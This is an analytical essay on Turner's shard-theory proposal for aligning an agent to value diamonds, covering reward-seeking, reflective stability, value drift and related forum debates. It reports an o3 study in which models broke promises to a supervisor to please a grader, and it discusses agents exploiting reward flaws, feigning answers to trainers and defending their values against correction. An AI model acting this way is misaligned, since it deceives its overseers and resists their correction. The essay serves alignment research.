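Turner's main defence against rival values is that the diamond shard forms first and keeps its lead. The commenter who doubted this for very large networks pointed out that as a network grows, each update changes it less and its response to updates becomes closer to linear, so the order of updates matters less. Such a network may learn much as an ideal statistician would, in which case a rule about glitter would grow alongside the rule about diamonds.

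The commenter also suggested a mechanism that would help Turner's case. Early in training, successful parts of a network might take over the unsuccessful parts around them, leaving those parts little to grow from. This would fit the rich-get-richer dynamics in Geodesic's toy model. But the commenter thought it too good to be true that real training would depart from ideal learning in exactly the ways alignment needs. Turner replied that being too good to be true does not cause anything to fail.

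*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a maze experiment in which an agent loses an early habit as it learns to find cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random place in the rest. The agent first moves up and left with equal probability. Later it heads reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it can. It goes straight to the cheese only in the last phase.

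This result is somewhat encouraging for Turner's proposal, because an agent that starts out following glitter might stop doing so if the trainers keep penalizing the mistake. But the experiment also counts against "job security" for the diamond concept. The corner habit earned plenty of reward, yet a rule that earned more replaced it. If some later concept predicts the trainers' rewards better than "diamond" does, the same process could favour that concept.

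A more capable agent might resist such a change. One commenter suggested that the outcome depends on whether the agent notices the trainers' mistakes before or after it begins protecting its values. Wentworth expected it to notice the mistakes first, because exploiting a badly placed reward takes less advanced skill than controlling one's own training.

### Diamonds or reward

No concept predicts reward better than reward itself. Trainers can teach an agent to pursue diamonds rather than glitter by building a scene in which the two call for different actions and penalizing the wrong one, but this method doesn't work against pursuing reward, because an agent that correctly predicts what they will reward and does it is never penalized. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* makes the general point that a model pursuing the grader's approval can look the same in training as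 one that does what its developers intend. In Turner's curriculum, every success involves both a diamond and a reward, so the successes alone cannot show which one the agent is pursuing.

Højmark and colleagues tested for this motive in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a capability training run with no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

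| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more likely to follow the grader's taste on matters such as quotation marks, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

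Turner relied on the diamond shard's head start to keep the reward shard weak. However, o3 became more sensitive to the grader as training went on. That weakens his argument but doesn't refute it, because o3's training had no equivalent of the diamond, a single object that every task ended with.

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the boundary beyond which reward-seeking wins is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so multiplying the variety of the training by a fixed factor can offset each tenfold cut in the starting probability of reward-seeking. If the model is right, a head start for diamonds would delay the point at which reward-seeking wins, but a curriculum that keeps adding new kinds of task could eventually cancel that advantage.

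The o3 test's results would also be hard to interpret for Turner's agent, because the test does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal. An agent waiting for a chance to seize diamonds would try to please its trainers in the meantime, so it could look like a reward-seeker even if it wanted only diamonds.

### Exploiting its own idea of a diamond

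Even a strong diamond shard would rely on a flawed concept of diamonds. In the discussion under *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner gave a hypothetical example in which the part of the network that recognizes diamonds happens to respond very strongly to plans for diamond-shaped formations of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. A planner that scored every possible plan would find such a plan and carry it out.

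Turner argues that his agent would not search for ways to fool its own diamond detector, because its shards also influence which plans it thinks about. The agent can foresee that such a search would not produce diamonds, so the diamond shard weighs against it. Similarly, someone who values time with friends does not look for the thought that feels most like friendship, because that would probably end in daydreaming.

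Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant in the discussion, asked how this differs from refusing to think harder about charity for fear of being talked into something strange. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, have thought at length and reached conclusions that outsiders might see as mistakes of this kind. If an agent considers every possible plan, he asked, isn't thinking long and hard the same as searching for the plan that looks best by its values?

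Turner was confident that the answer is no. He reported that he usually considers at most three plans at a time, and that most of the work is deciding what to think about next. The number of plans matters because the more plans an agent compares, the more it tends to overrate the one that looks best. If all plans are equally good and the agent's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors, the best-looking of three plans will be overrated by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, the best-looking of a thousand by 3.2, and the best-looking of a million by 4.9. With errors like these, even a huge search does limited harm. But the bacteria plan is overrated by far more than a normal distribution would make likely, so the danger depends on whether the search ever reaches it.

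Another commenter objected that people, who are shard-based agents by Turner's account, regularly reason their way into cults and dangerous ideologies. An AI as competent as a whole society might have to do as much searching as a society does, and would then encounter as many dangerous ideas. Turner blamed most of the human cases on other people who promote such ideas, but he raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are because of the example of religion. He also admitted he had no general rule for which plans an agent would decline to examine.

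His defence covers only flaws that the agent can recognize as flaws. If training has taught the agent that convincing fakes are diamonds, it will see a plan to make fakes as a plan to make diamonds, and the shard will bid for that plan.

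## Whether the value would survive reflection

Suppose the training has worked, and the agent chooses its actions mainly for the diamonds they will bring. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner expects the agent to learn about itself as it keeps learning to predict what it will observe, because its observations now depend on its own decisions. An agent that has decided to open a door, for example, can better predict what it will see if it takes that decision into account. It also has to know its own desires. Turner imagines a person who wants pretzels only when a bag of them is near. If he plans to walk past the bag on his way out and forgets that it will make him want some, he will wrongly predict that he leaves without eating any. The agent similarly learns which situations activate which shards, and later how training changes the shards.

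### Why the agent would keep its value

Turner's argument that the agent would go on valuing diamonds has three premises:

1. The agent chooses between plans mainly by how many diamonds it expects from them.
2. It can predict how a change to itself would affect the number of diamonds.
3. It can decline such a change.

A plan that makes the agent care less about diamonds will lead to fewer diamonds, so the agent rejects it. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek some of the same means, such as resources, survival and the preservation of their goals.

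Turner thinks an AI is better placed than a person to protect its values. It can examine its own network, test a change before accepting it and undo a change that turns out badly. Its successors would be modified versions of a mind it already understands. It still faces an alignment problem of its own, because further training might strengthen its desire for power, or new surroundings might give a different shard more influence. One shard might also rewrite the agent in its own favour, which Turner calls an "internal coup".

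The argument applies equally to a wrong value. An agent that left training valuing glitter would defend that value against trainers who wanted it to value diamonds. *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* points out that if an AI's values are reflectively stable, nobody can change them later, so the trainers have to get them very precisely right.

The three premises also don't guarantee that a diamond value lasts. Suppose an upgrade would double the agent's output of diamonds but has a 40 percent chance of ending its interest in them. On average the upgrade yields 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times as many diamonds, so an agent that maximizes expected diamonds accepts it. After ten such upgrades, the expected output is 1.2^10, or about six, times the original, but the chance that the agent still wants diamonds is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. The lotteries in Turner's curriculum, which reward gambling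 for more diamonds, would make the agent more willing to take such risks.

In Turner's story, the AI removes its competitors first, so it can improve itself slowly and carefully. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of alignment proposals, asked what would happen if competitors remained. Competition might force an AI made of shards to turn itself into a more efficient optimizer before it was ready, much as people find it hard to stop their own AI race.

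The agent may also fail to foresee what a change will do. Turner conceded that its checks would miss some changes. An update might, for example, leave it uninterested in diamonds whenever it sees something red. He called that example unrealistic but was 70 percent confident that he could find a better one. *Value drift threat models* (2023) is more pessimistic about the early stages, arguing that the first AI to think really dangerous thoughts will probably not realize that those thoughts threaten its values unless someone has trained it to.

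Even an agent that sees the danger might "bend to temptation", as Turner put it. He had sometimes told himself not to open a web page because it would reward a habit he didn't want, and then opened it anyway. At such moments, a different shard controls the decision. An agent can therefore base nearly all its decisions on diamonds and still lose the value in the few situations where something else influences it more.

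A change in the agent's understanding of itself is harder to guard against, because the agent doesn't choose it. Turner's AI at first believes it is a robot, then learns that it is a program running on many servers. "Near diamonds" used to mean near the robot's body, but now it could mean near any of the servers, near the robot the program is controlling, or nothing. The shard for acquiring diamonds might survive this discovery better than the shard for being near them, since owning a diamond depends less on having a body. But the agent can't avoid the problem by staying ignorant of what it is, because it needs that knowledge to predict how changes will affect its values.

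### The values handshake

Turner doesn't expect the agent to remain a collection of shards. Suppose the shard for seeing diamonds sends the agent to look at some nearby diamonds, and the agent misses a brief chance to acquire 100 diamonds somewhere else. If it had acquired the distant diamonds first, it could have looked at the nearby ones afterwards. The shard for seeing diamonds and the shard for acquiring them would then both have got what they bid for, so both have reason to favour a change that makes the agent act in that order. Economists call a change that benefits some parties and harms none a Pareto improvement.

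Turner expects the agent to remove many such conflicts and end up with a utility function, a single scale on which it ranks every outcome. He calls this agreement among the shards a values handshake. The scale covers all the main shards' values, including diamonds acquired, time spent near diamonds, power gained and games won.

The example is easy because the shards conflict only over what to do first. If the diamond shard pushes the AI toward turning an asteroid into diamond and the power shard pushes it toward turning the same asteroid into computers, the AI can't resolve the conflict by doing one before the other. It has to divide the asteroid between the two uses or give all of it to one.

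In a later exchange with Wei Dai, Turner explained why he expected the settlement to be sensible. He imagined an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds but daydreams about dogs at work, and so ends up with less of both. Its shards would want to fix that, but they would reject a utility function that filled half the universe with a grotesque imitation of dogs, provided they could foresee the result, because it would be bad by their present standards. Wei Dai accepted this but asked what would happen if the shards made a mistake, since each might not be very smart or rational. That worry is hard to dismiss, because the agent would be choosing a rule for situations far outside its experience, and once it had adopted the rule, it would have a reason to protect it.

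### Loud and quiet values

Soares argued that even if training produced a diamond shard, the plan would fail once the agent began to reflect. He thought that what the shards become depends heavily on how the agent resolves its internal conflicts. For example, most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but a person can still drop a nuclear bomb that kills as many. The original feeling doesn't determine whether someone who notices this inconsistency will decide to care about distant people as much as nearby ones, or to care about nearby people only as much as they would if the question were put abstractly.

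His other example is a person who enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is stronger, but the unease may be what remains after reflection. Likewise, a diamond shard could dominate the agent's behaviour throughout training but give way to other values when the agent thinks about what it wants. Soares complained that Turner's section on reflection showed only that the agent would notice it had shards, and gave no reason to expect it to settle on diamonds.

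Turner replied that the reasons were in the next two parts of the story, on preventing value drift and on the handshake. He also thought loudness was some evidence, because people are more likely to endorse something they often do and greatly enjoy than something they don't enjoy. He argued that the mockery loses because it conflicts with kindness and empathy, which are powerful and remain active when the person reflects. A diamond shard, by contrast, competes with a power shard or a staple-making shard only over energy and materials, and the shards can trade, since one kind of comet might be better for staples and another for diamonds.

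This reply describes one way a strong shard could disappear and gives a reason the diamond shard might avoid it. It is less reassuring about shards that don't oppose diamonds but would compete for the same matter. Trade helps when each shard controls something the other can use, but a shard that can rewrite the agent may not need to trade. Turner called Soares's objection "a live and legit worry", though he denied that the outcome was impossible to understand.

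One reader proposed treating reflection like any other training context. The trainers would get the agent to reflect and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. On this view, whether the value survives depends on how strongly maze training activates the diamond shard when the agent is thinking about itself. But an agent sophisticated enough to reflect may also be able to give the answer its trainers want without believing it.

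### Two accounts of what remains

Turner guessed that a shard's influence on the agent's final values would be roughly proportional to its strength, once it passed a threshold at which the agent endorses it on reflection. He thought his own wish to avoid spiders might not appreciably shape his final values. Another participant in the discussion instead expected the final values to mostly extend the one or very few shards most closely tied to the agent's reflective thinking. In this view, a shard for doing science or seeking power would have an advantage because planning depends on it.

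The participant distinguished an urge to eat ice cream when he sees it from a belief that eating ice cream is morally valuable in itself. He had the urge but didn't expect to find the belief among his considered values. A reflective mind treats such an urge as a quirk to plan around. If the diamond shard is a similar urge attached to a planner that cares about other things, the planner may eventually remove it.

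An example with invented numbers shows how much these accounts differ. The diamond shard has a strength of 60, the power shard 25, the reward shard 10 and the games shard 5. The middle case below multiplies each shard's strength by a measure of how closely it is tied to planning, which is 0.9 for the power shard and 0.1 for the others.

| Shard | Share of resources if strength decides | Share if strength and ties to planning both count | Share if only the shard most tied to planning decides |
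|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Power | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Reward | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Games | 5% | 2% | 0% |

If reward and games fell below Turner's threshold, the diamond share in the first case would rise to 60/85, or about 71 percent. In the last case, the AI would make diamonds only where they were useful, perhaps for cutting tools.

In Turner's story, the diamond shard is more than an urge. It shapes plans from early in training, and every task gives the agent a reason to plan towards a diamond. If all four shards are equally tied to planning, the middle case gives diamonds 60 percent again. But the power shard is also useful in nearly every plan, so it is hard to see why the diamond shard would be more closely tied to planning. The disagreement is about a quantity that researchers might one day measure inside a network. The participant who gave the ice-cream example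 said he would love a theory of which shards survive.

### From reflexes to bargainers

Kokotajlo thought shard theory improved on earlier pictures but left a gap. Shards start as simple rules, such as approaching a diamond when one is near, and end as something like rational agents that negotiate with one another. Researchers had long found it mysterious how crude habits could turn into a rational agent, and Kokotajlo thought shard theory left the same mystery about the shards within an agent.

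Turner agreed that the gap was substantial, though smaller than Kokotajlo suggested. He pointed to his and Pope's account of a baby who has learned to grab juice when it is in front of them. One day the juice is behind the baby, who happens to turn around, sees it and drinks it. The reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. After many such episodes, the baby has a crude ability to plan. Learning also favours plans that hold together, because a baby who dithers between the juice and a friendly adult gets neither. This explains how shards could come to influence a shared planner, but not how they would come to make agreements about the distant future.

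In 2024, the AI researcher Richard Ngo made the complaint more sharply. He said shard theory was not a theory or even a hypothesis, and that its proponents were so eager to reject the idea of a rational maximizer that they ignored the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. The original account had compared most shards to a bacterium or a thermostat. Ngo would rather study a hierarchy in which simple habits combine into increasingly goal-directed parts. For example, ordinary concern for other people can develop into thorough utilitarianism.

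Turner answered that he had written about the question, once in some detail, but "got stuck and burned out" before getting past the introductory material. He felt that people had either misunderstood the theory or told him that everyone already knew it. He had also come to think theory was less important than checking whether real systems develop several shards for different situations, and he later found evidence of this in a network trained to solve mazes.

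The missing step affects the forecast of 60 percent. A shard as simple as a thermostat can't bargain for a fair share of the future. If some shards learn to bargain before others, they may settle the agent's values before the rest can take part, and nothing in the theory shows that the diamond shard would learn early.

### Timing and lock-in

Charlie Steiner's *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* raised the problem of choosing a curriculum, and Steiner saw a similar problem in the timing of reflection. An agent that becomes reflective too early will lock in simple goals that nobody wanted, while one that becomes reflective too late will already have begun to exploit flaws in the reward. Steiner thought a solution must exist in principle but saw no way for trainers to find it in time.

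Steiner used "lock-in" to mean whatever stops an agent from coming to maximize its reward as written. Some people, for example, avoid heroin because they know how strongly it would stimulate the brain's reward system. A reader objected that people reflect and pursue goals without locking in their values, since they change their moral views in response to what they learn. Steiner did not think the human example showed that future AIs would turn out equally well. Turner thought the case for goal preservation was strong but wanted more serious work on it, such as a mathematical theory of coalitions among values.

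One commenter asked whether the agent would notice its trainers' mistakes before or after it began protecting its values, and described what would happen in each case. If it notices them before, each time it successfully exploits them it strengthens a shard that favors exploiting them, and that shard eventually overtakes the diamond shard. If it notices them afterwards, it foresees that exploiting them would change what it wants, so it doesn't.

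Another participant disagreed with Wentworth and expected the agent to protect its values first, because an agent that predicts its own behaviour constantly practises modelling its shards but has little information about how the trainers assign rewards. Pretraining would also have taught it about addiction, in which a reward changes what a person wants. The commenter who had set out the two cases added that protecting the value might need little skill, since the agent mostly has to keep pursuing diamonds.

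For an AI that starts from a large pretrained network, the order in which it learns the concepts may matter less than Turner or Soares assumed, because such a network has learned about both addiction and careless graders before it receives any reward. The outcome then depends on which of these ideas affects its decisions during training. Turner admitted in 2025 that early thoughts about reward could grow stronger. If they do, the agent is less likely to protect its wish for diamonds in time.

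### Slow drift and several goals

In *The alignment stability problem* (2023), Seth Herd, who uses the human brain as a model for studying alignment, called Turner's plan "as good an answer as we've got" for keeping a learning agent's values stable. Herd agreed that a capable agent with one coherent goal would try to preserve it. An agent with several goals is less predictable, and might end up with only one of them after enough reflection and self-modification. People don't seem to narrow their goals this way. Most people who gain or lose a religion still want to help others and change only their beliefs about how. But people have short lives and can't modify themselves much.

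Herd also worried about drift too slow to notice. In an essay published shortly before the diamond story, Turner had argued that dominant shards would try to stop other shards from growing stronger relative to them. Herd thought this might prevent sudden changes to the agent's central value, but not subtle ones over years or centuries. If each update weakened the diamond shard by 0.1 percent, too little for the agent to detect, the shard would have about 37 percent of its original strength after a thousand updates. An agent that compared itself with a much older copy might notice the change and correct it, if it still cared enough to do so.

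In September 2024, Herd added that he had found no other work on stability for complex systems with many goals, and no longer expected anyone to solve the problem without help from a superintelligence. He thought developers were more likely to build AI that follows instructions, so that people could notice and correct changes in its values. That would avoid Turner's problem but create another, because rival humans would each command powerful AIs.

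### Whether useful work requires reflection

Soares doubts that an AI built to avoid these problems by not reflecting much could do the most valuable research. Holden Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) describes a test case the two worked through. In it, a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 learns to imitate an alignment researcher called Alice, with only about ten episodes of reinforcement learning at the end. Karnofsky chose this setup to be relatively safe, because a faithful copy of Alice would be as safe as Alice.

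Soares thought the model would probably be dangerous anyway, because to go beyond existing research it would have to keep asking what it was really trying to do and why. It is hard to ask this about a research plan without sometimes asking it about one's larger aims, and a person who does so may conclude that they never cared about what they thought they did. Soares also expected the AI to correct some mistakes more readily than others. If its habits of gaining knowledge and resources fail in a new situation, it will notice that it isn't gaining any, but nothing similar will alert it if its habits of avoiding terrible actions fail. Similarly, a diamond AI would notice a shortage of whatever it counts as diamonds, but not that it had begun to count the wrong things.

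Karnofsky put Soares's confidence in this view at about 85 percent and did not share it. He could imagine excellent alignment research coming from an AI that was dumb in many ways and not reflective enough to modify itself much. A later reviewer partly agreed with Soares, reporting that thinking about alignment had led them to reflect a good deal on their own values.

Karnofsky proposed that Soares change his mind if AIs trained by roughly the methods of 2023 did really useful alignment research with little sign of reflecting or reconciling their goals. The research had to be about as impressive as the 20th percentile of a list of existing work he gave, which included Turner's diamond proposal. Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, because he thought much of the alignment work that gave others hope was obviously hopeless.

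There is little direct evidence from language models. In a paper with the same title as the forum post on unreflective alignment, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) observed that the models of the time did not obviously have problems with reflective stability, but proposed a way such problems could arise later. A model that is stuck on a task might step back and consider how it would act if its priorities were different, which is often sensible. If its preferences are also unstable, the change of priorities might last. On this account, a model's values could change through ordinary problem-solving, without the model setting out to revise them.

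The training studies described earlier are only indirect evidence about whether a value would survive reflection. The beneficial traits that OpenAI's researchers instilled persisted under adversarial pressure, but that pressure came from outside the model. Versions of o3 did become more sensitive to their grader during training, but this doesn't show what a model would do if it recognized such a change and could refuse it.
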